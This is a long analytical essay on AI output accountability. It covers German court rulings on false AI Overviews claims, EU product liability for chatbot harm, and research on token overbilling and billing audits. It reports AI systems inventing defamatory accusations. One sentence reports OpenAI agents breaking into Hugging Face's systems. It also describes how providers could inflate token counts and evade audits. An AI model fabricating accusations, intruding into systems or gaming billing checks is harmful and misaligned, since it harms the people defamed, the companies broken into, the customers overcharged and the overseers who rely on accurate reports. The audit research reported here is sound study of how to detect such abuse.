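Google also declined to accept that the January overviews had appeared, saying it had no knowledge of this. The court left open whether a company may plead ignorance of its own service's output. It accepted two emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a whole page of results from February as sufficient evidence. The publishers had applied for an interim injunction, which requires a claimant to make the facts credible but not to prove them fully. In a full trial, a defendant could challenge a screenshot's authenticity more strongly, and repeating the search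 could not settle the question, though an output log could if the provider had kept one.

### The defences that relied on changing text

Google's first objection was that the order the publishers wanted was too vague. The order did not specify the search terms or the web pages behind the overviews, so Google said it could not tell which searches the ban would cover. The worry is reasonable because Google generates a new text for every search.

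The court answered that the publishers did not need to specify the search terms. They had attached the overviews and asked for a ban on certain claims "as shown below", which identified the claims precisely enough. It added that Google's autocomplete had suggested the search, which Google had not disputed. If the publishers had needed to list every search that might produce the claims, Google could have complied with the order while still showing the same accusation for a slightly different query.

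Google's second objection was that machine learning had since revised the text, so nobody could retrieve the original version. Google concluded that there was no urgency and no risk of repetition, which German law requires for an injunction. It also presented the revision as proof that it had met its duty to check the text.

The court accepted that the overviews vary and that the original ones were not appearing at the time. But it still found a risk that the claims would return, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Such an undertaking is the usual way to remove the risk in German law. The court also could not rule out, even on Google's own account, that the algorithms would display the same claims again.

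Under the second reason, the variability of the service counts against its operator. A model that writes a new answer each time can repeat an old mistake without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a corrected article on a newspaper's website stays corrected unless somebody restores the old version. Later overviews without the mistake are therefore only weak evidence that it has gone for good. Even 100 independent searches without a false claim are compatible with the claim appearing in up to about 3% of searches. Google could have made a stronger case by describing a specific correction, such as a filter for the disputed claims, and showing how it worked. The judgment mentions only the revision by machine learning, which could mean a lasting repair or just a different result.

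### Why the overview was Google's own statement

Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts give search engines considerable protection. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after somebody reports an infringement that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that no search engine can check every page it links to, and that the internet would be almost unusable without search engines.

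The Munich court found that neither reason applies to an AI Overview. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting the people who wrote them. The internet also remains usable without overviews, because the ordinary list of links already helps people find information.

The court also noted that the overviews opened with "Yes", arranged the alleged misconduct under their own headings and advised readers what to do about it. Most importantly, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

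Another argument was that if Google were liable only for obvious errors, nobody would be liable for an invented claim that takes some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages for claims those pages did not contain.

Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, for which a publisher is liable even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives. It also said that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

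The court considered limiting Google's duty to check an overview to cases where somebody has complained. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice, by email and through the form. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose content an overview is. A company that receives a complaint may have to compare the disputed text with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. It then needs to know exactly what the complainant saw, which is difficult if it keeps no copy.

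Google also defended the content by pointing to reviews in which customers complained about unfriendly service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court replied that reviews by unknown users do not show that an accusation is true. A party that makes a factual claim damaging to someone's reputation has to support its truth, and Google had not done so. Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law protects more strongly. But they were based on false factual claims, and the court gave less weight to an opinion that came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

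### What the injunction forbids

The court banned eight claims about the first publisher and seven about the second. They include allegations of running scams, having links to the other firms, luring customers into subscription traps and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and its managers could in principle face detention. The court refused to limit the ban to Germany.

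The difference between eight and seven arises because the two January texts differed. The accusation about bills after phone calls appeared only on 26 January, in an overview that named only the first publisher. The second publisher therefore could not get a ban on it, although the same model might later generate that accusation against either publisher. Claimants can ask a court to ban the statements they have captured, so those who search more often are likely to get broader protection.

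The court refused two of the publishers' requests. It did not ban the claim that they worked with a debt collector, because that claim alone is not damaging enough to oblige Google to show that it is true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. It also refused to ban the claim that they sell subscriptions in a dubious way and collect debts, because it found that neither overview contained it. But in the screenshots that LG München I reproduces, the text of 20 January ends with a warning about a well-known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The court may have read this as a description of the scheme and not of the publisher, or it may have overlooked the sentence.

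### Judging compliance when the wording changes

An injunction that covered only the exact words of January would be almost worthless, since the model may never write them again. German courts generally read such orders as covering any statement that is the same in substance. This solves the problem of trivial rewording, but somebody still has to decide which new texts are close enough:

| Possible new overview | Likely result |
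|---|---|
| Links the publisher to one of the other firms in different words | Violation |
| Tells readers not to confuse the publisher with one of those firms | Allowed; the court treated such a text as no longer in dispute |
| Reports that the publisher works with a debt collector | Not covered by the order |
| Reports that some reviewers could not reach the publisher by phone | Uncertain |

The last case is difficult because the order forbids the claim that the publisher cannot be reached by phone, and accurately reporting what reviewers wrote is a different statement. The court held Google responsible for customer complaints that the model had reworded as facts. It did not have to decide whether Google would be responsible for an overview that clearly attributed the complaints to individual customers.

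The publishers also have to find a violation before they can ask for a fine, and they see only their own searches. Suppose a banned claim reappears in 1% of overviews. A publisher who runs ten independent searches a week would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 5,000 other people ran the same search in that time, about 50 of them would have read the claim. The publisher should save each result as a full page, with the date and search terms, and preferably with a witness present. Proof matters more at this stage because a fine requires the claimant to prove the violation and the court to find Google at fault.

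Google can monitor compliance much more easily. Its software could check every overview that names the publisher against the list of banned claims before displaying it. The filter would miss some banned claims and block some permitted ones, and Google would have to test it on many differently worded texts. A simpler solution is to show no overview for searches that include the publisher's name. This would almost certainly comply with the order, but it would remove accurate overviews, including the helpful one that distinguished the publisher from the dubious firm. Grünecker warns that broad liability could encourage such overly restrictive moderation. The loss would be small for two publishers but would grow if thousands of companies obtained similar orders.

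### Google's appeal

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. A Google spokesperson told MediaPost (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*) that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews displays web content. There was no public appeal ruling by early December 2026. Because this is an interim case, the appeal can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Federal Court of Justice could settle the question only if someone brings a full action.

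Google's description fits the court's most important reason, that the model had invented links found in none of its sources. A higher court could uphold the injunction on that ground alone, without affecting accurate summaries. But the current judgment also bans complaints that may well have come from real reviews, because Google's model had reworded them, and nearly every overview rewords its sources.

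### Two other German decisions

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result. A cosmetics company had searched Google for "Duftzwillinge" (cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes), and both AI Overviews and the chat-like AI Mode had listed imitations of its brands. The company said this infringed its trademarks. The court noted that Google generates new text for each search, so the answers are not reliably repeatable (LG Berlin II, 2026).

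In Berlin, Google again argued that the application was too vague, in more detail than in Munich. It said that an infringement consists of the search terms, the text, the boxes beside it and the linked pages together, and that the application would have to include all of them. On that view, a claimant could hardly ever describe an infringement broadly enough to prevent the next one. The Berlin court rejected the argument much as the Munich court had. The claimant objected to its brands appearing in the texts whatever the source, so it did not have to list the sources.

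The company still lost, because trademark law applies a different test. A business infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and can direct that use. The court found that Google met neither condition. In its view, users understand that the AI summarises other people's pages, and the content depends on what those pages contain. The court also dismissed the unfair competition claim, because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete.

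Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice, since the system creates each answer dynamically from outside information. The rulings differ partly because the facts did. The overviews in Berlin repeated comparisons that sellers of imitations had published, whereas those in Munich contained accusations that nobody had published. But the courts also disagree about how much control Google has. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google has no decisive influence on what a text contains. Both are partly right, because Google doesn't choose the words of a particular answer but does choose the model, the instructions, the amount of randomness and any checks before the answer appears.

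Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports a third case, similar to the one in Munich, in which a court in Aachen barred false answers about a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. On 28 August 2026, a colleague told him that a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from work produced a detailed answer in AI Mode. The answer attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him, all of which concerned another former professor. Google told him it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change this. A later search with additional terms produced similar texts, so the error did not depend on one exact query.

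### What American claimants have to prove

In Germany, the publishers had to show that the claims had appeared and might appear again. They did not have to prove that Google was at fault or that they had lost customers. In an American defamation case, the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at least negligent, and caused harm. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The claimant can win damages even if the answer never recurs, but needs a record of it and evidence of the harm it caused.

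In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, the claimant lost even though he could prove what ChatGPT had written. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. The journalist kept the answer, which gave Walters his proof. But the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors. It also found no negligence or actual malice, and no harm for which Walters could recover damages. The only known reader had established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue. OpenAI's warnings helped its defence in Georgia, but a similar argument failed for Google in Munich, where the court expected readers to believe what an overview said.

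Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes in answers from its models. Google objected that he had misused developer tools to provoke errors and had not identified anyone who was misled. In July 2026 the court allowed the case to proceed. At that stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would amount to defamation if true, so Starbuck still has to prove them. He will need to show that the false answers reached someone other than him and his lawyers. If he counts as a public figure, his earlier complaints to Google could be important evidence of what the company knew.

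The amended complaint in *Keene v. Google* lists false statements that varied over more than a year. Such a list makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a single unlucky answer, and false statements made after a complaint can support an argument that the company was at fault. But it also gives the claimant more to prove. Under American law, the claimant generally has to prove separately that each materially different statement was false and was communicated to somebody else, and the deadline for suing may run separately for each. A dated screenshot can establish the wording of one version. To measure the harm, the claimant would also need to know how many people received each version, and only Google's output logs could show that, if the company has kept them.

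## The EU Product Liability Directive and evidence that only the provider holds

The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop making false claims about them, but someone who ends up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice wants compensation. That person may be unable to get the chatbot to repeat the advice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can, under certain conditions, presume that the product was defective.

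The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), still give that date. The previous directive, from 1985, covers only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law.

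The launch date of a hosted model may be hard to establish. A chatbot launched in 2025 could stay under the old rules until its provider substantially modifies it, which counts as a new launch. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk. Someone harmed in 2027 may therefore need to know which version produced the output and how it differed from the previous one, which usually only the provider knows.

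### Which products and which harm

Under one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer. But the same recital excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. A provider could argue that a wrong dosage given by a chatbot is also information, no different from a misprint in a medical handbook.

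The claimant can answer that the complaint is about the software that wrote the dosage. Unlike a publisher, which sells a fixed text, a chatbot composes a new one for each user. Another recital supports the claimant, because it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The claimant's reading seems better, because otherwise the Directive would not cover most of the harm caused by chatbots' answers, but the courts have not yet decided.

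Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property that the owner uses only for work. The rule for data is stricter, so a laptop used for both work and leisure is covered but files used for both are not. Compensation includes resulting financial losses, such as lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows it.

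The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It would therefore not help a voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot, a programmer who lost a day's work to a serving error, or the publishers in Munich. They would have to rely on other laws, which might require them to prove fault.

### Disclosure and the five presumptions

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented the court with enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask it to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in a form that others can understand.

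The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, such as other users whose conversations are in the logs. So a claimant would probably find it harder to get millions of strangers' conversations than the publishers did in New York. The defendant can also ask for evidence, such as the claimant's medical records or the rest of the conversation.

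Article 10 then allows the court to presume a defect or a causal link in five situations. The provider can rebut each presumption, but the directive does not specify how, so the last column gives likely examples:

| What the court presumes | Condition | How the provider might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The provider fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Prove from other evidence that the product was safe enough |
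| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Show that the breach did not make the product unsafe |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Show that something else, such as a tampered device, was responsible |
| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Show another cause, such as an earlier illness |
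| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove that the product was sound |

The last presumption fits AI cases best. The recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make a case too complex to prove in the usual way. The claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive but need not prove it or explain how the model works. The claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

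### A dosage answer that nobody can reproduce

Suppose that in March 2027 a man asks a chatbot launched that January for the highest safe daily dose of a painkiller. The chatbot gives him four times the correct amount. He takes that dose for two days and damages his liver. He has a screenshot of the answer, but when his lawyer repeats the question 200 times, the chatbot gives the correct dose every time.

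Those 200 correct answers are weak evidence against him. If the chatbot makes this mistake once in 10,000 answers, the lawyer had only a 2% chance of seeing it. The lawyer would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance. Even then, the model or its settings may have changed since March.

Hospital records can prove the injury. The man also has to show that he received the answer and acted on it. His evidence is the screenshot, a half-empty packet, and perhaps the chat history in his account. This should be enough to make his claim plausible and obtain disclosure. If he had saved nothing, the court might find the claim implausible and never order the provider to search its logs.

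He should then ask for the output log of his conversation, the model version and serving configuration, any web pages the model read, fault reports from that day, and the provider's own tests of medical answers. A fault report could show that a bug like Anthropic's in August 2025 had removed the correct number from the model's options. The provider could not then escape liability by showing that the chatbot worked properly at launch, because manufacturers remain liable for later defects in software they control, including defects that an update introduces.

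If the log is complete and includes any hidden reasoning, the provider can also feed the conversation back into the same model and calculate how probable the wrong number was when the model wrote it. The claimant cannot do this. A probability of 5% would mean that about one in 20 such conversations goes wrong at that point, while one in a billion would suggest a serving fault or a forged screenshot.

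Whether a court could order this calculation is less clear. The recitals mention compiling and classifying available evidence, but running a model again produces new evidence. A provider that wants to rebut a presumption of defect would still have good reason to rerun the model voluntarily.

Even if the man proves a defect, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if he was partly at fault, for example because he ignored the maximum dose printed on the packet. The provider cannot rely on a disclaimer in the same way, since warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. Its terms of use also cannot exclude its liability to him.

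### If the provider kept no log

A provider can disclose only what it has, and the directive contains no general duty to keep logs. What happens next depends on why the log is missing:

| What happened to the log | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider has it but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The provider deleted it after the lawsuit began | National law determines any further penalty; the court could well treat this as a failure to disclose |
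| The provider deleted it earlier, under its normal schedule | No automatic presumption; the claimant can argue that proof has become excessively difficult |
| The law required the product to be able to keep logs, and it could not | The court presumes a defect, if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage |

The third situation is probably the most common. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the provider deletes logs on a 30-day schedule like OpenAI's, a user could sue well within the deadline and find that the log had been deleted years earlier. The directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law, so a claimant in some countries may have no quick way to obtain a copy of the log. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, raises the same concern about UK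 claims, saying that before a case begins, it is especially hard to show a software defect without access to the software.

The man still has a case without the log. His screenshot shows a dangerous answer to a foreseeable question, so a court could find it likely that the chatbot was defective. He could also argue that the answer was an obvious malfunction, for which the directive's recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. That comparison is debatable, because anyone can see that the bottle has failed, while a wrong dosage looks like any other answer until somebody checks it.

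Deleting logs also weakens the provider's defence, because without its own record it can't easily expose a forged screenshot or show what the user had asked. But deletion also leaves it with no embarrassing record to disclose, and users' privacy is a legitimate reason to delete conversations. The directive leaves data protection law unchanged, so a provider can't keep everything just in case somebody sues.

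The fourth situation depends largely on the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as part of a medical device, to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk merely because someone asks it about medicine. Even a log that satisfies the Act may lack the seed or the full configuration needed to replay an answer.

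These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So for about the first year of the new liability rules, and longer for many medical devices, claimants can't use a breach of the Act's logging duties to establish a presumption of defect.

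### Whether one error in 10,000 is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. If one bottle in 10,000 explodes, a court can call that bottle defective. On this view, the bad answer the man received is like the exploding bottle, so the error rate doesn't matter.

But the product is the software rather than any single answer, and the same software also produced the 9,999 correct answers. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University describes this difficulty in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Traditional tests for defects assess a product's fixed condition, whereas products with AI components show "behavior". She writes that the law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products.

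A court that looks at the software as a whole would have to consider how serious the error is and how people use the product. An error rate of one in 10,000 is not a safety problem for restaurant tips, but if a million people a day ask about drug doses, it produces 100 dangerous answers a day. The court can't find the chatbot defective just because a better one exists, but it can consider whether the provider could have avoided the error.

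The temperature setting could be important evidence. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives the correct dose a probability of 99.99% and the wrong one 0.01%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio between the two, so the wrong dose would appear about once in 100 million answers. At temperature zero it would practically never appear. A provider that sampled at temperature 1 for medical questions could not call the error unavoidable, since it chose a setting that made the error 10,000 times more likely than at 0.5. The argument fails if the model gave the wrong dose the higher probability or a serving fault caused the mistake, so the claimant needs the configuration and the log.

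The provider might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the provider knew, and member states may restrict or exclude it. Developers know that models sometimes invent numbers, and 30,000 automated requests would probably have revealed this error. However, no provider can test every question that often. A court is more likely to expect such testing for the doses of common medicines than for an obscure question that nobody had asked.

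An error rate of one in 10,000 neither protects the provider from liability nor proves a defect. If the error is a potentially fatal dose of a common medicine, the claimant has a good case, especially if a simple check against an official list would have caught it.

One successful claim could also make later ones easier, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Users of the same model version arguably have products from the same series. To rely on the first judgment, a later claimant would have to show that the same version and configuration produced the output in their case, which again depends on the provider's records.

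### When the deployer has to answer

The man may never have dealt with the model's developer. Suppose he used a chatbot in the app of a pharmacy, the deployer, which bought the model from the developer. If the pharmacy sells the chatbot under its own name, the directive treats it as the manufacturer. The developer can also be liable for the model as a defective component. He can sue either company, or both, for the full amount.

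The pharmacy would probably have incomplete records. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, companies that build hosted models into their products often record inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration or any later processing. The provider may also have replaced the model since. The organisation legally required to explain a decision often cannot reconstruct it.

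A court can order the pharmacy to disclose only the evidence it has. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the man would do better to sue the developer as well. If the pharmacy pays him, it can try to recover the money from the developer, but it may not be able to show that the model was at fault. The developer can escape liability for its component by proving that the pharmacy's design or instructions caused the defect, and it would probably blame the system prompt that the pharmacy wrote.

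An open-weight model may be served by a host other than its developer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. A host that quantizes the model without the developer's consent might itself count as a manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification. The claimant would need the host's serving configuration to prove such a modification.

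A deployer can protect itself with a contract that requires the provider to record the version and configuration behind each answer and keep those records for at least three years. But a small pharmacy has little power to insist on such a contract. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to deployers, which are less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

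### Whether the law should go further

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for losses that the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied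 that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, and that Europe needs less regulation.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient. But the Act mainly imposes duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate the injured person. The product rules provide compensation, but only for certain kinds of harm, and they may not cover a model that causes damage during a test abroad, before the company has placed it on the European market. Reform would make the most difference in these gaps and would probably add little for the man with the liver damage.

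Businesses have more specific objections to the product rules. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, note that the directive doesn't define what counts as a failure to disclose, even though such a failure leads to a presumption of defect. A provider that hands over a heavily redacted log, or has lost half of it, cannot know in advance how a court will respond. It is also unclear which psychological conditions qualify for compensation and what medical evidence courts will require. Differences between national laws may encourage claimants to sue wherever the rules suit them best. Some EU digital rules are also hard to reconcile with duties on safety and security.

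The uncertainty about disclosure is a serious problem, and national courts could take years to resolve it. The concern about trade secrets is less persuasive, because courts can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing. The industry is also divided over new rules. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

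The UK's product liability regime still dates from 1987 and concentrates on physical goods. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission's *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals that would make software and AI systems products, cover the loss of data, and introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission wants to give businesses more certainty and make it easier for consumers to claim. It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, which would take effect only if Parliament acted on them.

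The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI. Until Parliament changes the law, someone in Britain who received the same wrong dosage would first have to argue that a hosted chatbot is a product.

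## Billing by the token, and what else providers gain from being hard to check

Customers depend on the provider's records even when nothing has gone wrong, because those records determine the bill. Most providers charge a fixed price per token. A customer can read the answer but can't see how the model divided it into tokens, and the same text can be divided in several ways.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". A dishonest provider could report seven, for instance "T", "ang", "ier", the comma, "Mor", "oc" and "co". The customer would receive the same 16 characters and pay 75% more.

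### The incentive to report more tokens

The group had already analysed the incentive. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, treat the customer and the provider as what economists call a principal and an agent, where one party pays the other for work it cannot observe. The provider's profit on an answer is

profit = reported tokens × price per token − generated tokens × cost per token − cost of cheating

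Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $6 to generate. On the four-token answer, an honest provider earns 40 millionths of a dollar, spends 24 and keeps 16. A provider that reports the same answer as seven tokens earns 70 and keeps 46, nearly three times as much, because splitting tokens on the bill adds almost nothing to the 24 it spends.

Competition strengthens the incentive to overreport tokens. A dishonest host could advertise $8 and report 25% more tokens than the model generated. It would collect as much per answer as an honest rival charging $10 but appear 20% cheaper, so buyers who compare hosts by price per token would choose it.

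One remedy is to make providers publish the probability of every token they report. Many providers sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a threshold such as 95% of the total probability. If a reported token falls outside that set, the model could not have produced it, and the customer can dispute the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the split of a text into the most tokens that still passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find it in a time that grows only moderately with the text's length. They show that a fast method for this task would also quickly solve a problem known to be hard, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

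But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split, because any longer split adds tokens to the bill. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true split if it isn't. In a test on a small Llama model, with 600 real chatbot prompts and a temperature of 1.3, the program overcharged customers by up to 11.2% at a sampling threshold of 99%. The maximum fell to 1.8% at a threshold of 95% and 0.28% at 90%.

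The check costs some computation, so cheating pays only if

chance that the split is plausible × extra tokens × price per token > cost of the check

If three extra tokens pass the check in 40% of answers, the provider gains the price of 1.2 tokens per answer on average. In the experiments, the gain usually exceeded the cost.

The method depends on random sampling. At high temperatures, more of the false splits look plausible, and the program succeeded at temperatures above 1. At a temperature of zero, apart from numerical noise, the model can produce only one split, which anyone with the weights could compute.

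### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of the token. They prove that, if an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, the only way to ensure that providers never gain by misreporting tokens is to price each token at the sum of its characters' prices. Single characters are also tokens, so a provider can report any word letter by letter. If "Morocco" cost less as one token than as seven letters, the provider would gain by reporting letters. If it cost more, a provider whose model had written the letters separately would gain by reporting one token.

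If tokens average four characters each, a price of $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. At that per-character price, "Tangier, Morocco", which has 16 characters, costs 40 millionths of a dollar however the provider splits it into tokens.

If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In a test with the small Llama model, a provider that had earned a 20% margin on every answer under per-token pricing would still have made a profit on 92.4% of them. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, many of them in languages other than English. A provider might respond by charging more for those languages or serving them less well. Charging by the character also wouldn't stop a provider from making answers longer.

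### Auditing the token count

The follow-up paper keeps the price per token and audits the counts instead. The auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model needs on average to write a given text, then compares this with the number reported. For an honest provider, the differences average zero. The auditor combines them in a running score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + *w* × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

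where *w* is a small weight fixed in advance. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who keeps betting that the provider reports too many tokens. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm at a score of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the audit lasts.

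For the small Llama model, the weight was 0.07. A provider that adds one token to every answer multiplies the score by about 1.07 per answer, so the score passes 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it passes 20 after 16. Real scores fluctuate more, but Artola Velasco and colleagues detected their simulated cheating providers in fewer than about 70 answers. In 450 audits of simulated honest providers, the score never reached 20. The auditor can also use old bills, so it may still catch a provider that stops cheating when the audit begins.

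The audit requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models would have to grant. The researchers did not test it on any real provider.

### Paying for text the customer cannot see

Reasoning models make billing harder to check because the customer often doesn't see most of the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, under which hidden reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". In its sample call, the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of roughly 330 tokens. About nine-tenths of the output charge was therefore for text the customer could not read.

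At $10 per million tokens, a provider that reported 1,000 extra reasoning tokens would add one cent to the bill for a call. The customer could repeat the request, but a model reasons at different lengths on different runs, so a different count would not prove that the first was inflated.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider commit to a coded record of its hidden tokens, which a trusted third party then checks for relevance to the answer. In tests this caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider could evade this audit and two others, including the running score, because all three rely on evidence the provider controls. The paper concludes that honest billing needs evidence from another source, such as secure hardware, a cryptographic proof or a third party that reruns the computation. A rerun is far more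 useful if serving is repeatable, because otherwise even an honest count can differ from the rerun's.

### Longer answers and larger bills

A provider that counts tokens correctly can still charge more by making its answers longer. In September 2026, *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models. The researchers sent each service 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction that normally lengthens the answer. If a service already pads its answers, the instruction should add less length. Seven of the 15 showed this pattern.

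On four open-weight models with harmless system prompts, the test falsely flagged fewer than 2% of honest set-ups on average and 7.3% in the worst case. Even at the worst rate, 15 honest services would produce seven or more false alarms in only about one in 24,000 studies.

Besides chance, another possible innocent explanation is that newer models respond less to the instruction. The test flagged seven services, all of which offered versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, and none of the four that offered GPT-4o-mini. Running the same test on OpenAI's own endpoint would help to show whether the models are the cause. Chen and colleagues state that their result does not prove deliberate padding, and they did not name the services because a wrong accusation could harm an honest one.

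There is also some evidence that gateways bill incorrectly. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists possible discrepancies, including charges for stored tokens and for tokens that were never processed. According to Chen and colleagues, that audit found billing deviations of up to 62.8%. A deviation may come from fraud, a software fault or a different way of counting.

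### What faster serving is worth

Speed is the best-documented gain from non-deterministic serving, and a legitimate one. Thinking Machines timed an 8-billion-parameter model answering 1,000 requests on one GPU. It took 26 seconds with the normal routines and 55 with batch-invariant ones. Improving one of the batch-invariant routines reduced the time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. The researchers had made little effort to optimise the routines, and *Detent* has since reported much smaller delays on other models.

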